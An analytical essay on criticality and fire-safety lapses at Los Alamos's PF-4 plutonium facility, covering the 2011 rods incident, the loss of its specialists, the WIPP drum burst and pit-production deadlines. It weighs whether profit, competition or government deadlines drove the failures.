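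On 11 August the photographer became free while the engineer was at a late lunch, and the researcher started without her. He had no permission to work in that glovebox, and he saw the limits posted on it but did not read them. He took the rods out of their canisters, which were there to keep them apart. He then moved four rods to join the other four, which put too much plutonium in one location. He also picked up a metal bar that marked the boundary between the two locations and used it to prop up some of the rods. Each of these actions broke a separate control. According to Malone, the total was about 25 per cent over the limit.

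The three controls failed together because the same man misunderstood all of them. He usually handled very small quantities in gloveboxes that each counted as a single location, and he had never seen a boundary bar. He had also watched the casting, when all the plutonium was in one place, and saw no harm in putting it together again. The glovebox was meant to have several layers of protection, but they all depended on its user having read the sign.

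The engineer came in at about 2.15 p.m., realised something was wrong, and suggested that he put the rods back while she raised the alarm. He did so, although the written rule was to stop, move at least 15 feet away and leave everything alone, because hands reaching into the box can raise k. Her supervisor told her by telephone that a casting job in the same room should run to completion. Some people in the room did not learn of the problem for 20 to 30 minutes, and one technician spent that time at a computer near the glovebox.

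The criticality specialists got the call at about 2.35. They walked ten minutes to a car park, searched three storeys for their vehicle, drove five miles, and reached the room at about 3.15. By then the rods were back in a safe arrangement.

It is uncertain how close this came to an accident. The headline of Malone's article calls it a near-disaster, and according to a caption, a few more rods would have caused a disaster. Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's leading criticality specialist, told Malone that the workers "got lucky", because they could have brought in more material. But all the plutonium had been together during casting without going critical, and the limits include a safety margin. Neither Malone nor the laboratory gives a value of k for the arrangement in the photograph. The specialists had never analysed rods lying loose on the glovebox floor, so nobody in the room could have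 known how much margin was left.

The laboratory's investigators found weak training and unfinished paperwork, but no time pressure to photograph the rods, which were going to stay in the glovebox for a month or more. Each group certified its own plutonium handlers, and the quarterly test could consist of moving one item correctly. In March 2011 managers had announced that every glovebox would have an owner and that further instructions would follow. The investigators could not find those instructions, and ordinary workers could not see the list of owners.

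The laboratory responded by completely overhauling its certification of handlers at PF-4. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011* (Broderick and Davis, 2011), a memo by the safety board's site representatives, describes the new process, which included an exam, a practical demonstration and an oral board. The representatives thought it more credible than the system used elsewhere at the laboratory. The handlers had requalified by the end of January 2012.

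### Why the specialists left

The criticality specialists who set the handlers' limits were leaving while the handlers retrained. Bowen told Malone that 12 of the 14 left within about a year and a half, and he blamed managers who did not value the work. He said an official from URS, one of the companies in the consortium that ran the laboratory, had told him "all the time" that the laboratory did not need a criticality safety programme, and that URS could make more money by replacing the team with its own employees. The official did not answer Malone's messages.

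Bowen also says managers delayed calling the specialists in August 2011 because they feared headlines. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's timeline, in which the specialists heard about the problem within about 20 minutes. Other evidence supports his broader complaint. DOE's own panel of criticality experts reported in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management", and Nichols says people left because of mismanagement. But Bowen's word is the main evidence for the claim about profit.

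The laboratory had been short of specialists for years before the rods incident. In 2006, two months after the consortium took over, the safety board concluded that the laboratory would have to more than triple its specialist staff of ten. The head of high-hazard operations replied that the laboratory did not believe an accidental chain reaction was "credible", although such accidents had killed three people there. NNSA had found in 2005, when the University of California still ran the laboratory alone, that the criticality programme did not meet federal requirements, and Bowen says of that period, "We couldn't prove we were safe."

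The programme was especially vulnerable to resignations because much of it was not written down and depended on what its specialists knew. *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Kupferer and McComb, 2013), a review by the safety board's staff, reports that before 2005 the programme relied more on their knowledge and experience than on written evaluations. In 2006 the laboratory began a plan to write a proper evaluation for every operation. The deadline for meeting the standards slipped from 2007 to 2008, then 2010, then 2011. When DOE checked in 2010, it found no record that a committee created in 2007 to fix the problems had met. The written evaluations were still incomplete when the specialists resigned.

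By mid-2013 the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, helped by three part-time subcontractors. It had calculated that it needed 17.

### What the safety board's staff found in 2013

Kupferer and McComb visited PF-4 in May 2013. They counted 16 criticality infractions (breaches of a limit or control) in 2011, 15 in 2012, and 15 in the first half of 2013. They suspected that the 2011 retraining was wearing off and suggested a refresher course.

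The jump is unlikely to be due to chance. If infractions had occurred at a steady rate throughout those two and a half years, the last six months would have had 15 or more only about 3 per cent of the time (author's calculation). But infractions are counted only when somebody notices them. Laboratory staff found nine of the 15 in 2013, NNSA's local office found five, and the board's staff found one during their visit. If inspectors were looking harder that spring, the count would have risen even if the work was no worse. After so much retraining, workers may also have recognised breaches they would once have missed.

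The condition of the controls is better evidence because it does not depend on what people report. Of 419 operations with nuclear material in PF-4, 110 had no proper evaluation. Most of the criticality limits did not appear in the operating procedures. Operators typically worked without the procedures and relied on signs posted at the gloveboxes. Some signs were unclear or inconsistent, and the laboratory did not require formal approval for them.

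The calculations also left little room for error. In the 12 evaluations that Kupferer and McComb examined, the laboratory accepted any arrangement with k up to 0.98. The remaining 0.02 had to cover the inaccuracy of the computer model and a safety margin. The inaccuracy took up 0.0099 to 0.0186, which left a safety margin of 0.0101 to 0.0014. Livermore and Y-12, a DOE uranium plant in Tennessee, typically used 0.02 for the safety margin alone. Eight of the 12 evaluations included abnormal conditions in which k was above 0.96, and many of these would have failed with a safety margin of 0.02.

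One incident during the visit shows how much influence production staff had. The inspectors noticed a container of nuclear material in a part of a glovebox where the rules allowed none. Laboratory staff correctly cleared the room and called the specialists. But at the review the next day, several plutonium handlers and production managers argued that the container's placement broke no rule because the box contained no liquid at the time. Senior managers overruled them. The objectors may have had a point about the physics, since dry plutonium is safer than wet, but a limit gives little protection if the people it constrains can decide when it applies, especially when few specialists are left to argue with them.

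The push to stop work came from outside the laboratory. The Center for Public Integrity reports that four federal experts told Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, that Los Alamos did not have enough people who knew how to keep plutonium from going critical. Miller called the director, Charles McMillan, and recommended closing the plutonium operations immediately. McMillan, who had thought he could fix the problems while work continued, was reluctant at first but agreed during the call and stopped the work within a day. Nichols says that McMillan did not realise how serious the problem was "until we took notice and helped him take notice."

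### Why the restart took years

McMillan told staff that a pause of less than a year would not significantly affect the laboratory's work. But the restart was slow because the laboratory was doing work it should have finished years earlier. NNSA (2013) told the safety board in a letter that staff had to check that the safety documents for each activity described the real work, walk through the procedure to see whether anyone could follow it as written, and add any missing limits. After a specialist's review, the director or a senior deputy approved the restart. Staff walked through about 300 procedures and found that about 280 documents setting criticality limits needed changes.

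This created a large backlog for a handful of specialists, and NNSA wrote that their workload was generally what delayed the restart. The laboratory borrowed staff from Livermore and another DOE laboratory and brought back retirees to mentor recruits. It could not replace the lost specialists quickly. An engineer needs about 18 months of training to qualify in criticality safety and up to five years to become proficient. James McConnell, a senior NNSA safety official, said that few people wanted the job, particularly at a site as remote as Los Alamos.

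According to NNSA's letter, the laboratory's own investigators concluded that earlier reviews had already identified most of the problems underlying the 2013 infractions. The first root cause they listed was that managers had "not yet fully embraced" their commitment to criticality safety. NNSA promised to examine its own role as well, including why it and the laboratory had let staffing decline for so long.

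Low-risk work resumed first, and by July 2014 about two-thirds of PF-4's work was under way again, according to Jacobson (2014), in *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4 Work*. A laboratory official told Jacobson, "We're not up against a calendar," but the laboratory had set up a "war room" to support restart work seven days a week. In May the chairman of the safety board had warned that McMillan was trying to restart high-risk operations without first setting written safety benchmarks. Federal teams did not assess the readiness of pit manufacturing until November 2015, according to the Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016). In March 2017 NNSA's head, Frank Klotz, announced that all plutonium activities had resumed, but three months later the laboratory still did not have permission to work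 with plutonium liquids.

Los Alamos repeated old mistakes as work resumed after the 2013 pause. In May 2015 NNSA's local office complained of more than 60 unresolved infractions, some of them years old, according to *Safety Culture, Incidents, and Issues at LANL*, a set of official reports compiled by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog. The office worried most about unidentified liquids in process equipment, because liquids carry a higher criticality risk. That month, workers packed too much plutonium into a waste drum after specialists miscalculated how much it could hold. The safety board's inspectors wrote that the issues were very similar to those behind the pause. In June 2016 workers mopped up a plutonium spill with cheesecloth, which DOE had prohibited for this purpose since 1994 because it can catch fire.

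### A failing grade, and what it measured

Every year DOE sends the safety board a report grading its sites on criticality safety. In NNSA's *2016 Annual Metrics Report to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2017), Los Alamos was the only one of 24 sites graded red, which means it did not meet expectations. The following year it was graded red for both the health of its programme and its day-to-day operations, according to NNSA's *2017 Annual Metrics Report to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2018).

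| Los Alamos, fiscal year | Grade | Infractions | Programme breaches of DOE rules or industry standards | Qualified specialists | Their average experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Yellow | 25 | 21 | 8 | 10 years |
| 2016 | Red | 24 | 24 | 9 | 8.8 years |
| 2017 | Red | 31 | 31 | 9 | 6.25 years |

Los Alamos's grade fell from yellow to red in 2016 because NNSA changed its grading method, according to a footnote. NNSA had previously graded Los Alamos against the laboratory's own improvement goals, and by that method the 2016 grade would still have been yellow. In 2016 NNSA used the full requirements, which the laboratory had been breaking since at least 2005. The red grade was therefore more accurate, but it does not show that safety got worse that year.

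Comparisons between sites also need care. In fiscal 2016 Y-12 reported 60 infractions, compared with 24 at Los Alamos, and still got a green grade. But each site uses its own criteria, and 35 of Y-12's 60 were minor. Malone writes that Los Alamos broke industry rules three times as often as the other 23 sites combined, based on 24 programme breaches at Los Alamos and eight at the others. Los Alamos found 21 of its 24 itself, and a laboratory that searches its own records for faults will have a worse count than one that does not.

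The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. In three years Los Alamos hired 15 criticality staff and lost 10, and the average experience of its qualified staff fell by more than a third. In February 2017 the laboratory had 10 fully qualified engineers, while the safety board said it needed 27. But a shortage alone did not lead to a red grade. Y-12 also had fewer specialists than it needed in 2016 and was graded green, with 22 qualified people who averaged 15.5 years of experience. Los Alamos was short of experience as well as staff, and still had a backlog of inadequate evaluations.

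Laboratory managers thought the criticism unfair. *Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab* (Bryan, 2017) reports an internal memo in which they told employees that outsiders were promoting "a misleading narrative" and that PF-4 had passed more than a dozen independent reviews. NNSA was less defensive. In its 2017 report card, it noted continuing improvement and attributed the red grades partly to old evaluations that the laboratory had not yet corrected. It said extra precautions were meant to keep the work safe in the meantime. "They're not where we need them yet," McConnell told a public hearing that June.

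### The record since 2017

In August 2017, a crew in PF-4's casting room moved plutonium without using a checklist required every time. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 1, 2017* (Plaue, 2017) treats this as a criticality safety event. After discovering the problem, the crew moved nuclear material twice more to protect product quality and security before reporting the problem. NNSA officials said that the amount was well within safe parameters and that a chain reaction was never a risk (O'Neill, *NNSA: No Risk Of An Inadvertent Criticality At LANL*).

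NNSA may well be right about the physics, but the crew's response is still worrying. Six years earlier, two workers had also moved plutonium after noticing a problem, when they should have stepped back. Since then the laboratory had rewritten its procedures, retrained its handlers and closed the building, partly so that people would stop and call for help. These measures changed the written rules more than workers' habits. Moving the material back or finishing the job still seemed sensible to the workers, and in both cases nothing bad happened to show them otherwise.

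Lapses continued after the consortium Triad took over the laboratory in 2018. The Los Alamos Study Group lists another criticality infraction in February 2021, when workers moved material in breach of PF-4's safety rules, and a container of nuclear material stored incorrectly in August 2022. It also lists a June 2022 GAO report, which found that the contractor was improving in safety but still faced challenges. In February 2024 the trade newspaper Exchange Monitor reported a warning from the safety board that fire sprinklers for gloveboxes could cause a criticality accident by adding water to the plutonium. There are too few incidents to show whether lapses have become rarer.

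The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has also come to see criticality safety as a problem for the whole weapons complex. Its *Nuclear Criticality Safety Review* (2024) covered programmes across DOE's defence nuclear facilities. In the accompanying letter, the board welcomed DOE's recent workshops as a step towards dealing with "complex-wide challenges". In May 2026 DOE was still reporting to Congress on its response to the board's recommendations.

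### Did market competition have any part in this?

No commercial rival threatened Los Alamos during this period. The researcher who moved the rods was in no hurry, and the laboratory was already failing to meet the standards in 2005, before any company had a share in running it. Its managers neglected the programme because it produced no visible results and because no worker had died in a criticality accident since 1958. Such neglect can last for years in a public laboratory because an accident is unlikely in any one year, even when the controls are poor.

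Profit and production pressure are more plausible causes. If Bowen's account is right, a company's wish to earn more helped drive out the specialists. After 2006 the government also offered the contractors bonuses for meeting production deadlines, and Bowen says operations staff under pressure sometimes assumed a shortcut would be all right and went over the limits. In late 2013 a group of experts commissioned by the laboratory traced nine weaknesses in its safety culture to a "production focus". But the production pressure came from the government, which chose the deadlines and wrote the bonuses into the contract, rather than from a need to stay ahead of a competitor.

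Insulation from the market may even have made the shortage of specialists worse. McConnell pointed out that plutonium work is mostly confined to weapons, so few jobs elsewhere teach the necessary skills. If Los Alamos had commercial counterparts, it could have hired from them after its own experts left. But those companies could also have hired its experts away, so the net effect is uncertain.

An accident at a commercial plant in Tokaimura, Japan, is evidence on the other side. In September 1999 workers there put too much enriched uranium together and started a chain reaction that continued on and off for 20 hours. Two of them died. According to a specialist whom Malone quotes, officials of JCO, the company that ran the plant, admitted encouraging shortcuts to increase productivity. Nothing as bad has happened at Los Alamos since 1958. The accident shows that a company's drive for output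 can lead it to neglect the same precautions that Los Alamos neglected without any competitors, though one accident cannot show that commercial plants are more dangerous on average.

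## Do production deadlines do the harm that market competition is blamed for?

A government can set its own laboratory a deadline, and managers who miss it may lose bonuses, funding or their jobs. Since 2012 Los Alamos has worked under a deadline for removing old waste and another for making pits, and accidents or lapses happened during both. But the deadlines did not necessarily cause them. To blame a deadline, one has to show that people dropped or weakened a precaution to meet it, and that the precaution would have prevented the accident.

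### The waste drum that burst underground

DOE buries plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in the salt beds of south-eastern New Mexico. On 14 February 2014 a drum from Los Alamos burst in one of the plant's underground rooms, and some of the radioactive material escaped to the surface through an exhaust duct. DOE's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2015) reports low levels of internal contamination in 21 people and traces of plutonium and americium, another radioactive metal, outside the site. The plant then took no waste for about three years.

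The drum held nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing. Nitrates supply oxygen when they react, so a fuel mixed with them can burn without air, as charcoal does in gunpowder. Waste packers add an absorbent to soak up any liquid in the salts. Mineral absorbents such as clay are safe because they cannot burn, but the packers at Los Alamos used a wheat-based cat litter, which does burn. The litter and the salts reacted and gave off heat, which sped up the reaction until the drum burst. An independent technical team appointed by DOE (2015) traced the whole release to this drum. Investigators found the burst drum in row 16 of the stacks and heat damage as far away as row 7, and they concluded that flying embers had spread the fire.

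The packers used the litter because the consortium that ran Los Alamos had changed its glovebox procedure, not because they were careless. The consortium's reviewers failed to see that the change would mix an organic absorbent with nitrates. DOE's *Phase II Accident Investigation Board Briefing* (2015) also lists failures in later checks. The programme that certified drums for burial did not work out how the new procedure altered the waste. DOE's audits of that programme left out key parts of the packing process, and the laboratory's records were not detailed enough to show what each drum contained. The investigators judged the accident preventable. They attributed the root causes partly to the consortium and partly to NNSA's local office and the national waste programme, which should have made sure the procedures were sound.

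The deadline was itself a safety measure. In 2011 a wildfire burned close to the area where Los Alamos kept thousands of waste drums above ground. In January 2012 DOE agreed with New Mexico to remove 3,706 cubic metres of this waste by 30 June 2014. The drum burst four and a half months before that deadline.

The investigators' briefing sorts the contributing causes into eleven areas, and schedule is not one of them. The closest is "Safety Culture and Stop Work", under which the investigators blamed the consortium, its subcontractor and NNSA's local office for not ensuring a strong safety culture among the people handling waste. These findings are consistent with schedule pressure, since people in a hurry review procedures badly and hesitate to stop work, but they are equally consistent with reviewers who did not know enough chemistry. The packers would have filled dangerous drums at any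 speed, because the procedure they were following specified the wrong absorbent.

Speed probably did increase the number of drums workers filled before anyone noticed the problem. Los Alamos National Laboratory put the nitrate drums it still had inside steel boxes, in a dome with temperature control and fire suppression, according to its web page *WIPP Accident Investigation Board Report* (2014).

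### A legal target for pits

Congress passed a law that called for at least 10 pits in 2024, 20 in 2025, 30 in 2026 and 80 in 2030. Los Alamos is to make the early ones, and a second plant, at DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, is to help reach 80. NNSA has acknowledged since 2021 that the country will not be making 80 a year by 2030.

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from weekly reports by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). According to DNFSB (2025), the laboratory completed its first production pit for the W87-1 warhead in October 2024. In August 2025 DOE was still expanding PF-4 to make at least 30 pits a year.

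In April 2025, Triad, the operating contractor, began moving PF-4 to round-the-clock work, seven days a week. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reports that Triad's managers had decided the pit mission needed continuous operation at this stage. Crews were also removing old gloveboxes and preparing rooms for new equipment while plutonium work continued in the building.

The target has affected safety rules too. In August 2025 the acting head of NNSA chartered a team to improve pit production. DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the team's tasks include reducing some safety requirements, simplifying waste policy and re-examining the controls against accidental chain reactions. The board asked for the team's draft plan by October 2025 and had not received it by July 2026, so it could not judge whether the team was weakening protection or removing rules that do little good.

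In February 2026 NNSA approved a new safety basis for PF-4, the set of hazard analyses and controls that the building must operate under. Triad put one part into effect early, lowering the earthquake-design and inspection requirements for gloveboxes. ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026) quotes the inspectors as saying that Triad did this because it was installing numerous gloveboxes for pit production and other goals, and the early change would make that work more efficient. Triad left new controls and other substantial changes to the last phase of a roughly year-long plan.

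The pit target helped decide which safety change came first, and that change made production easier. There are also innocent explanations for the order. Complicated controls take longer to introduce, and DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026) attributes the lower glovebox requirements to changes in the underlying rules since the old safety basis.

### The safety upgrades that waited for money

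The safety board has worried for years about a fire in PF-4 after an earthquake. In 2010 DOE promised to upgrade part of the ventilation so that its fans would still pull contaminated air through filters after a severe earthquake. NNSA dropped this plan in 2022, saying it would take far more work than the upgrades then planned. DOE now relies on the building's structure to contain the material and on the sprinklers to limit the fire.

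The choice affects how much anyone can know in advance. Engineers estimate the fraction of airborne radioactive material that would escape from a building, which they call the leak path factor. At Livermore's plutonium building, one stage of filters stops 99.9 per cent of the material and the next stops 99.8 per cent of the rest. While the fans are running, the fraction that escapes is 0.001 × 0.002, or two parts in a million. If the fans fail, Livermore assumes all the airborne material escapes.

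Los Alamos cannot use such a simple calculation because its analysts do not count the fans as protection for the public. They use computer models to estimate how a fire would grow, how quickly the sprinklers would cool it, and how much smoke would leak through doors and cracks. For the first floor of PF-4 after an earthquake expected once in 2,500 years, they get a fraction between 0.016 and 0.067. With the sprinklers and other controls, their estimate of the dose to a member of the public falls from 257 rem to about 7 rem. DOE's guideline is 25 rem, so the real dose would exceed it only if it were more than about three and a half times the estimate (author's calculation).

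DNFSB's staff doubted that the analysts had been cautious enough. The models depend on assumptions about which doors are open and which inner walls are still standing, and nobody had calculated how errors in one model would carry into the next. The laboratory replied that other assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. For example, the analysis treats the plutonium as already airborne when the fire starts. Its analysts also said that the sprinklers would work even with three times the expected amount of burnable material in a room. The board's staff accepted that the controls were adequate overall, but thought the weaknesses in the analysis made physical upgrades more important.

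Several of those upgrades were late when the staff reported in August 2025.

| Upgrade | Purpose | Position in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake-resistant fans for more of the ventilation | Keep air moving through the filters | Paused or delayed over funding |
| New diesel generator | More reliable backup power | Paused or delayed over funding |
| Replacement for an obsolete uninterruptible power supply | Keep safety systems running in a power cut | Paused or delayed over funding, with much of the equipment already on site |
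| Second uninterruptible power supply | Back up the first | In progress |
| Separate water supply for neighbouring buildings | Stop a broken pipe elsewhere from cutting off PF-4's sprinklers | Possible delay over the route of the new pipes |
| Earthquake-resistant emergency lights | Help workers leave quickly | More than half in place, the rest dependent on schedules and funding |

These delays are hard to reconcile with the argument that public money lets an organisation afford spare capacity. The ventilation project lost some of its protection in 2016, when DOE stopped funding it as a separate budget item and split it into smaller projects paid for from operating funds. In June 2026 the board's inspectors found that a backup path in the waste-treatment system at the laboratory's tritium building had been out of service for about a year. When the working path shut down, the building had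 to suspend normal operations for three days.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium "Pit" Bomb Core Production Over Safety*, an article by a campaign group, contrasts the delays with the laboratory's pit budget, which was due to rise by 15 per cent, or about $220 million (author's calculation), to $1.7 billion in fiscal 2026. The contrast suggests that pit production may have taken money from the upgrades, but DNFSB does not report that it did.

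Some of the pit money also pays for safety. New gloveboxes meet earthquake standards, and the pit programme is prioritising upgrades to some of the old ones. Many of the gloveboxes that would fail in an earthquake are used for heat-source plutonium (plutonium-238). This material accounts for much of PF-4's overall risk, but Congress has set no annual target for it. The evidence supports a narrower complaint, that work with a deadline gets safety money sooner than the most hazardous work does.

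### What went wrong in 2025 and 2026

DOE plans to send PF-4 a large amount of heat-source plutonium from Idaho National Laboratory for repackaging. DOE headquarters had to give special approval for the risk, because an earthquake during some of this work could give people outside the site very high radiation doses. Around the start of December 2025, workers were cutting open one of the Idaho containers in a glovebox when it rapidly lost pressure. DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026) records that on 9 February, workers removing an old cutting tool found plutonium fragments that the burst had forced underneath it. They stopped, reported the problem and put the fragments in a strong container. Los Alamos paused deliveries of this material until it could prevent a repeat.

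Pressure inside a plutonium-238 package had also caused the August 2003 exposure. The workers in 2025 were better protected because they were opening their container in a glovebox, while those in 2003 were handling theirs in a storeroom.

Around 10 April 2026, a night shift was moving a bag of cut piping out of a laboratory room when the bag broke. It left a trail of brown, sticky, radioactive material along a corridor and contaminated several workers' protective equipment. DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for that month notes many similarities to a spill in May 2025. After the 2025 spill, Triad ordered staff to use three layers of bags, or extra-thick ones, for sharp waste. The April crew followed this rule by using three layers, but the material still spilled.

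On 8 May 2026 workers replacing a ventilation fan at PF-4 fitted a solid plate inside a duct, which affected the barrier that keeps contamination inside the building. They did not tell the operations centre, so its staff did not take the precautions that the safety rules require for such work. Staff discovered the omission the next day and declared a violation. The plate was sound and DNFSB reports no release. Similar omissions had occurred in 2021 and in 2025, when a construction crew drilled through the building's wall. The May violation happened during an improvement to the ventilation, not during pit production.

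The fire broke out on 15 June 2026 in a glovebox furnace where staff were heating a resin to test a treatment process. They had a permit to leave it unattended. When they came back, they noticed an odd smell, then saw smoke and flames. They shut off the furnace, raised the alarm and left with everyone else, and the fire burned itself out. DNFSB reports no injuries and no spread of contamination. The resin was clean, and the only nuclear material in the box was residue from earlier work. If the furnace followed its programme, the resin should have been too cool to ignite, and by late June nobody had explained why it ignited.

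The inspectors counted this as the fourth preventable glovebox fire since January 2023. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) describes the other three. On 9 January 2023, a disc of grit paper caught fire as workers moved it between gloveboxes. On 6 November 2023, old material flashed and burned while workers were pulverising it. On 27 March 2025, a saw blade sparked and started a fire while workers were cutting samples.

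None of the fires hurt anyone. A worse one could damage the glovebox and set off the room's sprinklers, which could cause a nuclear criticality, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos glovebox fire sprinklers could cause criticality, safety watchdog says* (2024).

DOE standards call for automatic fire suppression in gloveboxes, but most gloveboxes in PF-4 have none. Since about 2017 the laboratory has relied on specialists to evaluate the fire hazards of each operation and recommend other precautions. This works only if a specialist reevaluates the hazards whenever the operation changes. According to DNFSB, in three of the four fires, including the latest, someone had changed the work in a way that added fire hazards, and no specialist had evaluated the change.

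Reviewers made a similar mistake with the waste drum when they approved a new procedure without understanding the chemistry. This suggests how a production target could cause harm even if nobody rushes. A growing programme often changes its equipment and procedures, an expert must check each change, and the experts may not keep up. But two of the four fires happened in 2023, and one of those involved old material, so the expansion of pit production can be only part of the explanation.

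### More work, or more dangerous work?

The argument about production pressure is that people do a job less carefully under a deadline. Testing it requires the number of lapses per hour worked, per glovebox operation or per pit, because total lapses can rise just because more work is being done. If PF-4 does twice as many jobs and has twice as many lapses, each job is as safe as before, although the total danger to workers and neighbours has doubled and they have reason to object.

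No public report gives such a rate for PF-4. DNFSB's weekly reports describe events but not how much work was done, and a rise in reported events could also come from inspectors looking harder. DOE was due to give the board its yearly criticality safety figures in January 2026 but had not done so by July.

The dates of the fires do not fit the idea that round-the-clock work caused them. Three happened in the 27 months before it began in mid-April 2025, and one in the 14 months after (author's calculation). The rate per month fell slightly, and the rate per hour worked would have fallen further if people were working more hours. One fire is too few to show that safety improved, and a bad year can also be chance. If PF-4 averaged two serious lapses a year, it would have four or more in about one year in seven by chance alone (author's calculation).

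The corridor spill is the incident most closely connected to the expansion. It happened at night, and the bag contained piping from equipment that crews were removing. Neither fact shows that the crew hurried, and the inspectors did not blame fatigue or the schedule. The ventilation violation happened because a work document did not identify the duct as part of a safety system. The heat-source accident happened in a programme separate from pit production.

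Other failings were long-standing or came from poor organisation. In June 2026, staff checking a database found small amounts of nuclear material in non-standard containers that had been outside the gloveboxes for several years. The same month, a crew sent to replace valves in PF-4's fire-water supply lacked some of the right fittings, so it replaced only one valve and Triad postponed the rest until the end of the year. In March, workers found a broken pipe on a sensor that monitors the ventilation and asked for a priority repair, but DNFSB reports a misunderstanding over how important the system was.

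N3B, a separate contractor that handles old waste at Los Alamos and makes no pits, also had lapses. In May 2026 it discovered that four of its waste workers were not enrolled in testing for radioactive material in the body. Weak everyday discipline across the site would explain this just as well as a pit deadline would, although waste removal has its own deadlines.

The evidence from the building's condition is mixed. In March 2026 PF-4's managers found that housekeeping and control of burnable material were getting worse. DNFSB (2026) adds that both had been improving since early 2025, including during the first months of round-the-clock work. The decline matters because the estimated dose of 7 rem after an earthquake depends on how much burnable material is in the building.

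The public record may not become much clearer. In July 2026 DNFSB stopped posting its inspectors' reports while it worked with DOE to review them for sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. At the end of that month, the latest weekly report on Los Alamos that Nuclear News could find covered the week ending 26 June. Some information still becomes public. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026) describes two narrowly avoided accidents at the waste repository, based on a September staff report.

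### NNSA's position

NNSA was strict in one fire safety decision in 2026 and more lenient in another. In March its local office refused to endorse one of Triad's fire evaluations for a glovebox, saying it had not adequately identified the hazards. In April it told Triad not to use the latest edition of a national fire standard until NNSA had studied the standard thoroughly. That edition requires an inert atmosphere, meaning one without oxygen to feed a fire, for all materials that can ignite spontaneously in air. NNSA argued that this requirement would greatly increase the burden on processes with a long record of safety.

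A long record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of such a rare event, for the same reasons that apply to injury rates and criticality accidents. But NNSA can fairly consider the cost of the stricter rule, and it may conclude that some processes need the rule and others don't. It would be more worrying if the temporary restriction became permanent without a published study.

### Is a government deadline as strong as a rival?

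The official accounts of the waste drum and of PF-4's recent lapses contain no admission like the one that followed the Tokaimura accident. The nearest equivalent at Los Alamos is still Bowen's account of shortcuts before the 2013 pause, and the experts' criticism of a "production focus" that year. The evidence that pressure changes how individual workers behave is therefore mostly more than a decade old. The recent evidence is about managers and officials, who decide which upgrades to pay for and which rules to change first.

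A government deadline puts less pressure on a laboratory than a competitor would in one important way, because the government can postpone it, as when the Navy and NASA waited in 2004. The law required Los Alamos to make ten production pits in the year it completed its first, and no other manufacturer took over the work. The laboratory was also able to stop deliveries of heat-source plutonium for months after a container burst.

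The lack of rivals also makes the pressure to keep producing worse. PF-4 is the only DOE building that can process large quantities of plutonium in many forms. If a competitive supplier closed to fix its safety problems, its customers could buy from somebody else, but NNSA has no alternative to PF-4, so a long closure holds up the whole weapons programme. NNSA also approves the building's safety basis, so when it considers a new precaution that would slow work there, it is deciding how much delay to accept in its own programme.

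## How far are the laboratories really shielded from competition and profit?

A public laboratory can be shielded from competition and profit in several separate ways, and Los Alamos has only some of these protections. NNSA can get its pits from only one building, at Los Alamos, so the laboratory has no competitor in making them. But it competes with Livermore to design weapons, and its operating contractor earns a fee and can lose the contract to another bidder.

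| Protection | Does Los Alamos have it? |
|---|---|
| Public funding | Yes, almost entirely |
| No rival for its product | Yes for pits, no for weapon designs |
| Reimbursement of costs | Yes |
| Government indemnity for nuclear accidents | Yes |
| No profit for the operator | No, and the fee has been much larger since 2006 |
| No threat of replacement | No, although NNSA rarely invites bids |

### The protections that are in place

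GAO's *Long-Term Strategies Needed to Improve Security and Management Oversight* (2008) puts Los Alamos's budget for fiscal 2007 at about $2.7 billion, of which $462 million (17 per cent) paid for more than 1,200 projects for other federal agencies and outside organisations. These customers could take their work elsewhere, but without them the laboratory would still have had more than four-fifths of its income. Public money doesn't guarantee stable employment, though. After a round of voluntary departures in January 2008, the workforce was around 11,000, down from about 13,000.

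Los Alamos can fail as a maker of pits for many years without losing its customer. In 2013, its PF-4 facility lost the aqueous nitrate process, one of its methods for recycling plutonium. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Triad, the current operating contractor, praises the company for restoring the process in fiscal 2025. Few suppliers with competitors could keep a customer through twelve years without such a capability.

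The government also repays the operator's allowable costs and adds a fee. A new ventilation fan or a month of retraining therefore costs the operator nothing, provided that NNSA accepts the expense as reasonable. This protection should do the most for safety, and it worked as intended in the 2004 stand-down. But it does not increase the laboratory's budget. If Congress provides no extra money for the fan, managers have to take the money from another programme, much as they would in a private firm. This is why safety upgrades at PF-4 could stall for lack of funds even though the contract reimburses them in full.

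The indemnity comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed it because private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents, and companies would not enter the industry without cover. Owners of commercial reactors must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. DOE's contractors get their cover from the government and pay no premium. If a fire at PF-4 spread plutonium over the neighbouring town, residents could sue, and DOE would pay the damages and legal costs for the operator, its subcontractors and its suppliers. In 2005 Congress set the limit at $10 billion per accident, to rise with inflation. The cover applies even if the operator was grossly negligent.

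There are good reasons for the arrangement. No sensible company would risk its whole business for a fee of tens of millions of dollars a year, and residents are better off with a claim against the US Treasury than against a bankrupt contractor. But the arrangement removes a private operator's largest financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

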